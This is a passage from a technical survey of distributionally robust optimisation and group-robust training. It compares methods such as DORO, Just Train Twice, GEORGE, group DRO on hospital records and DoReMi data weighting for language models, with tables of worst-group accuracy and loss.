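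Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested in *DORO* whether outliers explain why DRO did badly in their experiments. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their worst-group accuracy jumped up and down during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

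Next, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. This alone doesn't prove that outliers had caused DRO's problems, because the procedure also removes examples that are difficult but correctly labelled. They got stronger evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM then got only slightly worse, but both forms of DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

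Their remedy, also called DORO, ignores the highest losses in each batch before it looks for the worst case:

1. Compute the losses of all examples in the batch.
2. Discard the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Compute the CVaR or chi-squared loss of the rest, and update the model to reduce it.

On CelebA, the best settings for CVaR were $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.005$ with batches of 400, so each step discards the two examples with the highest losses and trains on roughly the next 80. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CelebA and CivilComments each have 16 overlapping groups.

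| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming improved every DRO result, but only trimmed CVaR on CelebA shows a large gain over ERM without a large loss elsewhere. Plain CVaR already beat ERM there by 12.5 points in worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 95.0% for ERM. Trimming raised the average to 92.9%. The gains on COMPAS are tiny. On CivilComments the confidence intervals of ERM and trimmed CVaR overlap, as do those of the two chi-squared methods on CelebA. Training also remained erratic. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from epoch to epoch was 8.6 points for ERM, 21.5 for CVaR and 16.8 for trimmed CVaR.

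The best values of $\alpha$ on CelebA were between 0.1 and 0.25. The smallest group makes up less than 1% of the data, so the CVaR bound at those values doesn't cover it. An $\alpha$ small enough to cover it would give weight to only about three examples in a batch of 400, which might explain why such a small value did worse.

Trimming has a theoretical guarantee too. Let $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ be the trimmed loss on the contaminated training distribution, let $\alpha$ be the size of the smallest group, and suppose that the mean squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$. Then the worst-group loss on clean data is at most

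$$\max\left\{ 3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}(\theta),\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}} \right\}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the second term is about 3, so the guarantee is weak even when only 1% of the data are outliers.

Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Zhai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm by constructing training data in which the rare, high-loss examples could be either outliers or a genuine part of the clean distribution, with no way to tell which from the data. Trimming assumes they are outliers. On CelebA, a batch of 400 contains about 3.4 blond men on average, so discarding the two examples with the highest losses could easily remove some that need protection.

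*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. A simple case shows how this might happen. Suppose that 60 points lie at 0 and 40 outliers lie at 10, and that we estimate the mean by repeatedly discarding the 40 points furthest from the current estimate and averaging the rest. If we start from 0, we discard the outliers and stay at 0. If we start from 10, we discard 40 of the good points, and the average of the rest is 6.7. The good points are still the furthest away, so we discard 40 of them again and the estimate stays at 6.7.

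### Inferring the groups from a first model

Another way to do without group labels is to estimate them. Most methods for correcting a spurious correlation need some group labels, including all but one of the methods Delzer and Bender compared in 2026.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first model's mistakes in place of group labels. They train this model with ERM and stop early, because a network that fits all its training data makes no mistakes on that data. They then train a second model, repeating the training examples that the first misclassified, called the error set, several times in each pass. The table compares worst-group test accuracies in per cent. Learning from Failure is an earlier method that trains two models side by side and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first, which favours easy ones.

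| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO (needs training group labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. CVaR improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 17.2 points on CelebA but by little on the other datasets, and its average accuracy on CelebA was 13.1 points lower than ERM's.

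The error set improves worst-group accuracy even though most of its examples come from outside the rarest group. On Waterbirds it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of it. More than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, whose background points to the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassified them because waterbirds of any kind are less common than landbirds. Removing them still lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. So the gain came almost entirely from changing the balance of the groups, much as in ordinary rebalancing, and not from the particular examples.

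CVaR also gives extra weight to badly fitted examples, but it chooses them afresh at every step, which helps to explain why it did worse than Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the chosen examples varied between 1% and 10%, and at times CVaR gave weight to only a fifth of that group. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set of Just Train Twice every 10 or 20 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% and 72.1% respectively, while with updates every 50 passes it was 88.6%. They don't have a theory of why a fixed set works better.

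The comparison leaves out class reweighting, which did slightly better than Just Train Twice in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues and does not require training a first model. Liu and colleagues themselves note that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) looks for groups in the first model's features instead of its mistakes. Its method, GEORGE, trains a network with ERM, takes the features from just before the last layer, and uses them to cluster the examples within each class. It then trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

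The clusters should be useful because a model's prediction depends only on these features. If its accuracy differs greatly between two groups within a class, their features must differ too. However, rare groups form small clusters, which standard clustering methods often missed, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and then filters out the spurious ones.

On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the worst group's error rate by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true labels. Using features from a network already trained on other images improved the clusters, and in some cases GEORGE then nearly matched group DRO.

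### Choosing a model without group labels

Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and DORO don't use group labels in training, but the results in both tables come from models chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The next table shows what happens on CelebA when models are chosen by average validation accuracy instead. The rows with 16 groups come from Zhai and colleagues, who changed only how they chose when to stop training. The rows with four groups come from Liu and colleagues, who chose all the settings by average accuracy.

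| Method | Groups | Worst-group accuracy, chosen with group labels | Worst-group accuracy, chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16 | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| CVaR ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 16 | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| CVaR with trimming | 16 | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| Chi-squared | 16 | 63.4 | 20.7 |
| Chi-squared with trimming | 16 | 65.4 | 22.1 |
| CVaR | 4 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 4 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
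| Just Train Twice | 4 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Without group labels, the advantage over ERM disappears. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy, narrowly ahead of trimmed CVaR and more than 20 points ahead of either chi-squared method. Just Train Twice lost half its accuracy on blond men. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% that ERM reached with labelled validation data. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, conditions under which reweighting has the least effect.

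Zhai and colleagues tried choosing the model with the lowest CVaR on the validation set, with and without trimming. For ERM and both forms of CVaR, this did worse than choosing by average accuracy. It helped the chi-squared methods, but they still didn't get above 30%. CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst-group loss, so a lower CVaR doesn't guarantee a lower worst-group loss, as models A and B showed. Zhai and colleagues also point out that, by the theorem of Hu and colleagues, no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy unless it makes some assumption about the groups.

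Only a few labels may be necessary. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues used a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set, or 993 images, was enough. A few labels can also be used more directly. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a first model to predict the groups from a few labelled examples and then runs group DRO on its predictions. But to label even a hundred images, somebody has to know which spurious correlation to look for.

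GEORGE avoids this by choosing its stopping point according to accuracy on the worst cluster in the validation set, and its clustering settings according to how well the clusters are separated. This assumes that the groups form distinct clusters in the features. In Sohoni and colleagues' experiments, worst-cluster accuracy was a useful guide to the true worst-group accuracy. On average, the gap between the two was less than half the gap between overall accuracy and true worst-group accuracy.

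*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposed a method that uses no group labels at any stage and needs no early stopping. Once a network fits every training example, its losses no longer distinguish the examples it has memorised from the rest. Kumar therefore applies a fixed perturbation to each input and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions change far more often for examples that contradict the spurious correlation, because the network fits these examples individually rather than by the rule it uses for the others. Rebalancing the training data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true group labels. Waterbirds is a favourable test because it has a single, strong spurious correlation and few exceptions to it.

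## Does it help on medical records and other naturally varied data?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew of a spurious correlation and built the groups around it. Medical records often have no such obvious correlation. A model may predict badly for some patients because the data include few similar patients, or because their outcomes are harder to predict. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested DRO and rebalancing on hospital records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, and found that neither consistently improved on ERM. A later benchmark reports large gains from group DRO on some clinical data, but the largest gain came mostly from flagging more patients as at risk.

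### Deaths, long stays and readmissions

Pfohl and colleagues used three databases. The largest came from Stanford's hospitals and covered 212,140 patients, with one admission each. The models had to predict at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, stay for seven days or more, or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 patients) and eICU (30,680), came from intensive care. For these, the models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data.

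Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, using one attribute at a time. They did not also split each group by label, as the four standard benchmarks do, so the group of women contains both those who died and those who survived.

They compared ERM on all patients with four alternatives: a separate model for each group, batches with equal numbers from each group, model selection by the worst group's result, and group DRO. They tried five versions of group DRO, which differ in how they decide which group is doing worst:

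- the average loss of the group, as in the original algorithm
- the average loss minus the part that comes from how common the outcome is
- the average loss plus a correction that grows with the size of the group
- the average loss plus a correction that shrinks with the size of the group
- the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient with the outcome than to one without it

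For each version, they selected one model by worst-group loss and another by worst-group AUC. They then measured AUC, loss and calibration error (the average gap between the predicted risk and an estimate of the true risk) in every group.

For deaths at Stanford, ERM had an AUC of 0.827 overall. The AUC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44, but only 0.73 for those aged 18 to 29 and those aged 75 to 89. So there was room for improvement in some groups, at least on paper. These are the statistically clear improvements over ERM that Pfohl and colleagues quantify for individual groups:

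| Method | Group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per batch | Black patients | Calibration error lower by 0.0035 |
| Separate models | Aged 18 to 29 | Calibration error lower by 0.0030 |
| Separate models | Aged 30 to 44 | Calibration error lower by 0.0027 |
| ERM selected by worst-group AUC | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUC higher by 0.013 |
| ERM selected by worst-group AUC | Women | AUC higher by 0.007 |
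| Group DRO | Aged 75 to 89 | Calibration error lower by 0.0037 |

Some of these changes are small in absolute terms but large relative to the baseline. For patients aged 18 to 29, of whom only 0.69% die, ERM's calibration error was 0.0063, and separate models roughly halved it. But thirteen groups and three metrics give 39 comparisons for each method, and at 95% confidence about one of them would show an improvement by chance. DRO's single improvement is therefore weak evidence that it helped any group.

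When patients were grouped by age, DRO also raised loss and calibration error and lowered AUC, especially for younger patients. On the other tasks, ERM was again the best method, with few exceptions. Some versions of DRO improved overall calibration when predicting long stays but did not lower the loss. For readmissions, no method improved on ERM.

The comparison slightly favoured ERM, because DRO had to use the network size, learning rate and dropout rate that had worked best for ERM. But every run used early stopping on held-out data, so the results are unlikely to be explained by a perfect fit to the training data, which made group DRO useless on CelebA. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and rare outcomes may have hidden real differences. For example, about 163 of the 8,189 Black patients in the Stanford data died, which leaves only about 41 deaths in a test set containing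 a quarter of the patients.

### When the worst group is just harder to predict

Suppose we know nothing about a patient except the death rate $p$ in their group, and predict that rate as their risk. The average loss is then the entropy of the outcome:

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. From these rates alone, the formula gives losses of 0.037 and 0.170. The older group's loss is more than four times as high, although we know equally little about both groups. Medical records lower these losses only slightly. For all patients together, the loss falls from 0.102 using the death rate alone to 0.090 with the ERM model.

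Pfohl and colleagues found that groups with higher death rates had higher losses under ERM, with few exceptions. Ordinary group DRO therefore treats the oldest patients as the worst group, even if the model can hardly do better for them. The group weights settle only when the losses are equal, which here would require the model to get much worse for younger patients. If two groups' losses stayed 0.13 apart, a step size of 0.1 would multiply the ratio of their weights by $e^{13}$, or about 440,000, in 1,000 steps.

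This fits the harm to younger patients. The version of DRO that subtracts the entropy did the least damage, as we would expect if raw losses were the problem. The version that uses AUC did the most, possibly because the AUC estimates were noisy. Even on the full test set, the AUC for patients aged 18 to 29 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.80.

Entropy is a rough correction, because groups with the same death rate can still differ in how well their records predict death. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) instead subtract an estimate of the lowest loss a model could reach for the group. This is close to the calibrated DRO that Słowik and Bottou proposed. Each group consists of patients who had the same combination of medical tests. A group with more tests can have a lower achievable loss even if the patients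 are otherwise alike, because a model may learn something from the extra tests and can ignore them if they don't help.

They estimate the achievable loss for each group as follows:

1. Split the group's training patients into several parts and hold one part out.
2. Choose a type of model by cross-validation on the remaining parts.
3. Train that type of model on the remaining parts and measure its loss on the part held out.
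4. Repeat this for every part and average the losses.
5. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups.

Their results suggest that this works only when the estimates are reliable. In one experiment, they used NHANES, a US health survey, to predict cardiovascular disease, and gave three groups different features so that their achievable losses differed. Their method had a worst-group loss of 0.590, compared with 0.622 for REMIND, an existing method based on ordinary group DRO. The two methods use different networks, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

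In a similar experiment on Fed-Heart, which contains 920 patients from four hospitals, their method left the worst group further from its achievable loss than REMIND did. One hospital had only 123 patients, and the uncertainty margin cut its estimated achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. Konti and colleagues suggest that unreliable estimates like this one partly explain the result.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

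Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including photographs, comments, chest X-rays and clinical notes. Each algorithm got 16 random combinations of settings, and they reran the best one with three random seeds. They distinguish four basic differences between training and test data:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
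- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than in the test data.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer in training than in the test data.
- Attribute generalisation: some values of an attribute never occur in training.

They conclude that existing algorithms help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but help little with attribute imbalance and not at all when some attribute values don't appear in the training data. However, their main comparison assumes the attributes are unlabelled, so group DRO uses the classes as its groups. This version averaged 64.5% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 64.3% for sampling the classes equally. More than half of DRO's gain over ERM comes from one dataset, the CheXpert chest X-rays, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. About 90% of those images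 belong to one class, and equal sampling reached 74.3%.

Yang and colleagues also ran the algorithms with group labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for six datasets outside the four standard benchmarks. The correlation column gives the normalised mutual information between attribute and label, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For comparison, it is 0.67 on Waterbirds, 0.11 on CelebA and 0.04 on MultiNLI.

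| Dataset | Correlation | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, equal sampling | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.13 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| CXRMultisite (pneumonia) | 0.13 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 1.1 | 98.3 | 84.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (any disease on an X-ray) | 0.01 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 78.2 | 76.9 |
| MIMICNotes (death, from clinical notes) | below 0.0001 | 18.7 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 91.1 | 76.1 |
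| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | 0.04 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on new backgrounds) | not applicable | 81.0 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

(These figures are optimistic for every method, because Yang and colleagues chose the models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The paper also gives much higher figures for ERM on MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite without group labels, 80.4% and 50.1%. ERM doesn't use the labels in training, and choosing by test accuracy should only help it, so the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile.)

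The MIMIC-CXR result is the best evidence here that group DRO can help on medical data without a strong spurious correlation. Group DRO improved worst-group performance by 5.5 points over ERM and 2.5 points over equal sampling, but lowered average performance by 1.3 points. Even the smallest group had 7,846 training images.

CXRMultisite does have a spurious correlation, which its creators introduced deliberately by combining X-rays from two sources so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from one and 90% of the healthy patients came from the other. But only about 1.5% of the images show pneumonia, so a model that called everyone healthy would match ERM's average accuracy of 98.3%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 19.3%, which is too low to be useful, and it varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points.

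### Splitting the groups by outcome

Yang and colleagues found that group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 54 points when predicting deaths on MIMICNotes, but it barely helped on the same kind of task in the study by Pfohl and colleagues. The main difference is probably that Yang and colleagues split their groups by outcome as well as by sex.

Suppose that patients with the same medical record have a true risk $p$ of dying. Predicting $p$ for them minimises the usual log loss. If the record determines which group they belong to, then raising that group's weight multiplies the loss for those who die and those who survive by the same factor, so the best prediction is still $p$. The weights matter only if the model can't predict the risk correctly for everyone, because it is too simple or has too little data. In the Stanford tasks, the networks and the dataset were large, and the inputs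 included age, sex, race and ethnicity, so one model could learn different patterns for different groups without sacrificing accuracy on one to improve it on another.

Groups split by outcome are different. If the patients who die have weight $w_1$ and the survivors have weight $w_0$, the best prediction $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In MIMICNotes, about 9.5% of the patients die, so giving both outcomes equal total weight requires $w_1/w_0$ to be about 9.5. The model then predicts death for anyone whose true risk is above 9.5%, whereas ERM predicts it only above 50%. The results look very much like such a change of threshold. The table shows percentages and includes balanced softmax, a method that corrects only for class sizes.

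| Measure on MIMICNotes | ERM | Group DRO | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 18.7 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Average accuracy | 91.1 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Share of predicted deaths that are correct | 63.1 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| AUC | 85.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Calibration error | 2.1 | 22.2 | 23.5 |

Group DRO flagged more people but was no better at ranking patients by risk, since the AUC is almost the same for all three methods. Out of 1,000 patients, about 95 die. ERM flags roughly 20 of them and a dozen or so survivors, while group DRO flags about 73 of them and more than 200 survivors. A hospital might well prefer group DRO, but it could probably get much the same result by lowering ERM's threshold, and would keep ERM's better calibration.

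Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on other datasets too. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to be worse calibrated and to have lower precision in their worst class, meaning that a smaller share of their predictions of that class were correct. Yang and colleagues consider this alarming for medical diagnosis, where false alarms matter. Pfohl and colleagues measured AUC, loss and calibration, none of which improves when only the decision threshold moves. This helps to explain why they found so little benefit.

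However, group DRO can miss a spurious correlation when the groups are defined without using the outcome. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* contains experiments on two collections of clinical notes and one of hate speech, each combining two sources. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the main test reversed this ratio. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed data, in per cent.

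| Task | ERM | Group DRO | Upsampling | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse mentioned in a note | 83 | 84 | 87 | 87 |
| Death, from clinical notes | 37 | 36 | 47 | 47 |
| Hate speech | 51 | 50 | 58 | 61 |

Group DRO may have failed because of how the groups were chosen, even though the correlation was strong and the researchers knew about it. The paper describes this family of methods as working on data divided by source. Both labels and both sources were equally common in training, so the positive rate was 80% in one source and 20% in the other. A model that guesses the label from the source alone is right 80% of the time in each. If the groups are the two sources, the model is equally accurate on both, and group DRO has nothing to correct. If the groups were split by both source and label, the same model would always be wrong in two of the four groups.

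### Choosing a model by its worst class

As the previous section showed, methods without group labels lost most of their advantage when researchers chose models by average accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested a simple alternative that needs only the ordinary class labels. They calculated the accuracy for each class on the validation set and stopped training when the lowest one peaked.

They compared the worst-group test accuracy under each stopping rule with the highest from any stopping point in the run. The table shows the average number of points lost.

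| Stopping rule | CelebA | CheXpert | MIMICNotes | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Highest AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 20.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 17.9 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best rule on 10 of the 12 datasets. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' point that no rule can be provably better than average accuracy without an assumption about the groups, because worst-class accuracy assumes that the worst group lies in the worst class and makes up enough of it to affect its accuracy. The assumption is reasonable for CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where one class is about nine times as common as the other. It is less safe for CelebA, where blond men make up under 6% of the blond people in the training set, so a model could get most of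 them wrong and still have high accuracy for the class.

The rule also favours models that recognise the rare class more often, so it can lead to the same kind of threshold change as group DRO did on MIMICNotes. When a model's predicted risks matter, the better worst-group accuracy may not justify that change.

### Groups that are missing from the training data

Group DRO prepares a model for changes in the proportions of known groups. It gives no guarantee for a hospital, camera or type of animal that never appeared in training. Researchers use the term "domain generalisation" for performance on such data.

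Yang and colleagues tested this on three of their datasets, including NICO++ and ImageNetBG. NICO++ shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. They removed every combination of object and context with fewer than 75 images from the training set and used those images only for validation and testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was within 0.2 points of ERM's. In ImageNetBG, the test images show familiar objects on changed backgrounds, and group DRO was 2.8 points worse than ERM. That dataset has no attribute labels, so group DRO could only use the classes as groups.

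The third dataset, Living17, contains 17 classes of living things, and the test set uses different subclasses from the training set. DRO over the classes reached 31.1%, compared with 27.7% for ERM. But sampling the classes equally, which should make little difference because they were already equal in size, reached 31.4%. A gain of three or four points is therefore weak evidence that DRO itself helps.

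Better initial training helped more with new combinations. Yang and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune a vision transformer, another type of image network, on NICO++, starting from versions trained on different image collections. Worst-group accuracy was 20% after initial training on 1.2 million images, 48% after 14 million, and 50% after 3.6 billion. When they chose the models without group labels, it was 33% with the smallest collection and 50% with the other two. These figures are noisy because some combinations have fewer than 50 test images, but the improvement is much larger than any group DRO achieved on this dataset.

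*DeconDTN-Toolkit* points to a similar pattern in DomainBed, a domain generalisation benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020. Specialised algorithms brought only small and inconsistent gains over ERM on that benchmark too.

### More patients or more information about them

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a particular group may require different data, either from more patients in that group or with additional information that makes the outcome less noisy. A new training method can't supply that additional information, because if two patients have identical records and only one dies, no weighting will help a model distinguish them.

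Konti and colleagues compared methods on Fed-Heart, which has data from four hospitals that recorded different subsets of the same clinical features. Using only the features all four had recorded, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.4% and group DRO 65.9%. Separate models, each using everything its own hospital had recorded, reached 74.8%. So the extra information raised worst-group accuracy by about ten points, compared with 1.5 for group DRO.

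On NHANES, by contrast, separate models did worse. The groups there differ in how much of the health assessment people completed. With only the shared features, ERM reached 65.0% in the worst group and group DRO 66.5%, while separate models with all the available features reached 60.8%. The shared features seem to contain most of the useful information about cardiovascular disease, so separate models gained little from the additional features and were each trained on fewer people. Konti and colleagues don't report whether group DRO's small lead over ERM is statistically significant on either dataset.

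Pfohl and colleagues also found that training a separate model for each group rarely improved on one model for everyone, apart from the calibration gains for younger patients. This suggests that fitting one group well did not make the model much worse for the others in their data, which leaves group DRO few trade-offs to make. They caution that their results don't show that ERM on a large dataset is enough to make a model equitable. Equity also depends on which outcome the model predicts, how the hospital measures it, and what happens to the patients the model flags.

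## Does it help language and speech models?

Many of the classifiers in the earlier sections were large enough to fit every training example, and the interpolation theorems give reason to expect that group weights then have little lasting effect. Group weights do affect the final model when it is a language model, which predicts each word of a text from the words before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model is trained on most of its text only once, so it has little chance to memorise it. Its loss can't reach zero either, because many different words could follow "the waiter brought us the". Training also has a fixed number of steps, so more steps on news means fewer on computer code.

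The group with the highest loss may just be the hardest to predict, as with the oldest hospital patients in the previous section.

### Why the highest loss can mark the wrong group

Suppose the training data contain 2 different restaurant reviews, which make up 10% of the sentences, and 1,000 different news sentences, which make up the rest. Within each kind, all sentences are equally common. A model that gives a total probability of $p$ to the reviews and $1-p$ to the news then has these losses:

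$$L_{\text{reviews}} = \log\frac{2}{p}, \qquad L_{\text{news}} = \log\frac{1000}{1-p}$$

A model trained on news alone would still have a loss of $\log 1000 \approx 6.91$, because there is no way to predict which of the 1,000 sentences comes next. For reviews, the lowest possible loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The excess loss is the model's loss on each kind of text minus the lowest possible loss for that kind.

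| Training method | Probability given to reviews | Loss, reviews | Loss, news | Excess, reviews | Excess, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 3.00 | 7.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Group DRO on the losses | 0.2% | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.22 | 0.00 |
| Group DRO on the excess losses | 50% | 1.39 | 7.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ordinary group DRO neglects the reviews because the news always has the higher loss. It lowers the news loss by 0.1 and raises the review loss by 3.9. The last row uses the calibrated DRO that Słowik and Bottou analysed in 2022, which avoids this by subtracting a baseline from each group's loss, equal to the lowest loss possible for that group. Language researchers were already using such baselines in 2019.

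The conflict in this example comes from predicting whole sentences without any context. A model that gives reviews a probability of 0.1 and otherwise predicts them perfectly incurs a penalty of at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ over the whole text, because the first few words usually show what kind of text it is. That is 0.12 per word in a 20-word sentence, but only 0.002 per word in a 1,000-word document. In long documents, groups compete mainly for training steps and the model's limited capacity.

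### Restaurant reviews mixed with news

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, measured how much unrelated text can harm a language model. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews mixed with varying amounts of news, then tested them on new Yelp sentences. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 32 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

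With ERM, the perplexity was 32 after training on Yelp reviews alone. Adding a small amount of news lowered it slightly, but adding nine news sentences for every review raised it to 43, even though the model still had all the reviews. The harm became large only when reviews made up less than about 40% of the mixture.

Their method, topic CVaR, applies CVaR to topics instead of individual sentences:

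1. Sort the sentences into ten topics with an automatic method that groups them by the words they contain.
2. Fit a simple model to each topic that predicts each word only from the previous one, and use its loss as the topic's baseline.
3. During training, rank the topics by their average excess loss so far.
4. Give the highest-ranked topics up to $1/\alpha$ times their ordinary weight, until the weight runs out.

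The simple models are far worse than a Transformer, but their losses can be well above the true minimum as long as the differences between topics are right. Adding the same constant to every baseline doesn't change which topic is worst.

In the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered the perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points compared with ERM, half of the increase that the news had caused. It also lowered the perplexity on TripAdvisor hotel reviews by 4 points, even though the training data contained none. When Oren and colleagues applied CVaR to individual sentences instead of topics, the perplexity rose above 80, which they attribute to garbled sentences that resemble no real test data. When they kept the topics but removed the baselines, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, as in the example above.

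The comparison doesn't include a baseline that simply samples the ten topics equally, so it doesn't show whether DRO was necessary. The test also measures performance on the kind of text that the method was meant to protect. ERM still did better on common news sentences.

### A small model that sets the proportions for a large one

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose training data instead of training the final model with it. Their main dataset was the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, or domains, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and web pages. The method has three stages:

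1. Train a small reference model with ERM on the default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and average the domain weights over all training steps.
3. Use these averages as the proportions of a new dataset, and train the large model on it with ERM.

The reference and proxy models each had 280 million parameters, and the large model had 8 billion. The excess loss is low for domains that are too random to predict, because the reference model also does badly on them, and for domains that the proxy has already learned. The weight therefore goes to text that the reference model predicts better than the proxy does.

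Web pages from one source, Pile-CC, rose from 11% to 61% of the data, and YouTube subtitles rose from 0.4% to 5%, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's loss nevertheless fell in all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random domains need few examples, and that training on the domains in between also helps with the rest.

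The table shows the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model per token (a word or part of a word) for proxies of different sizes.

| Source of the proportions | Loss in the worst domain | Average over domains |
|---|---|---|
| Default proportions of the Pile | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Proxy with 70 million parameters | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| Proxy with 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Proxy with 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
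| Proxy with 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

With the 280-million proxy, the worst domain's loss fell by 0.25 and the average loss fell by 0.24. DoReMi therefore improved the domains about equally and hardly narrowed the gap between them, which was already small. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 points. The large model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as a full run of the large one, so reaching that accuracy took less than half the computation of a full run in total.

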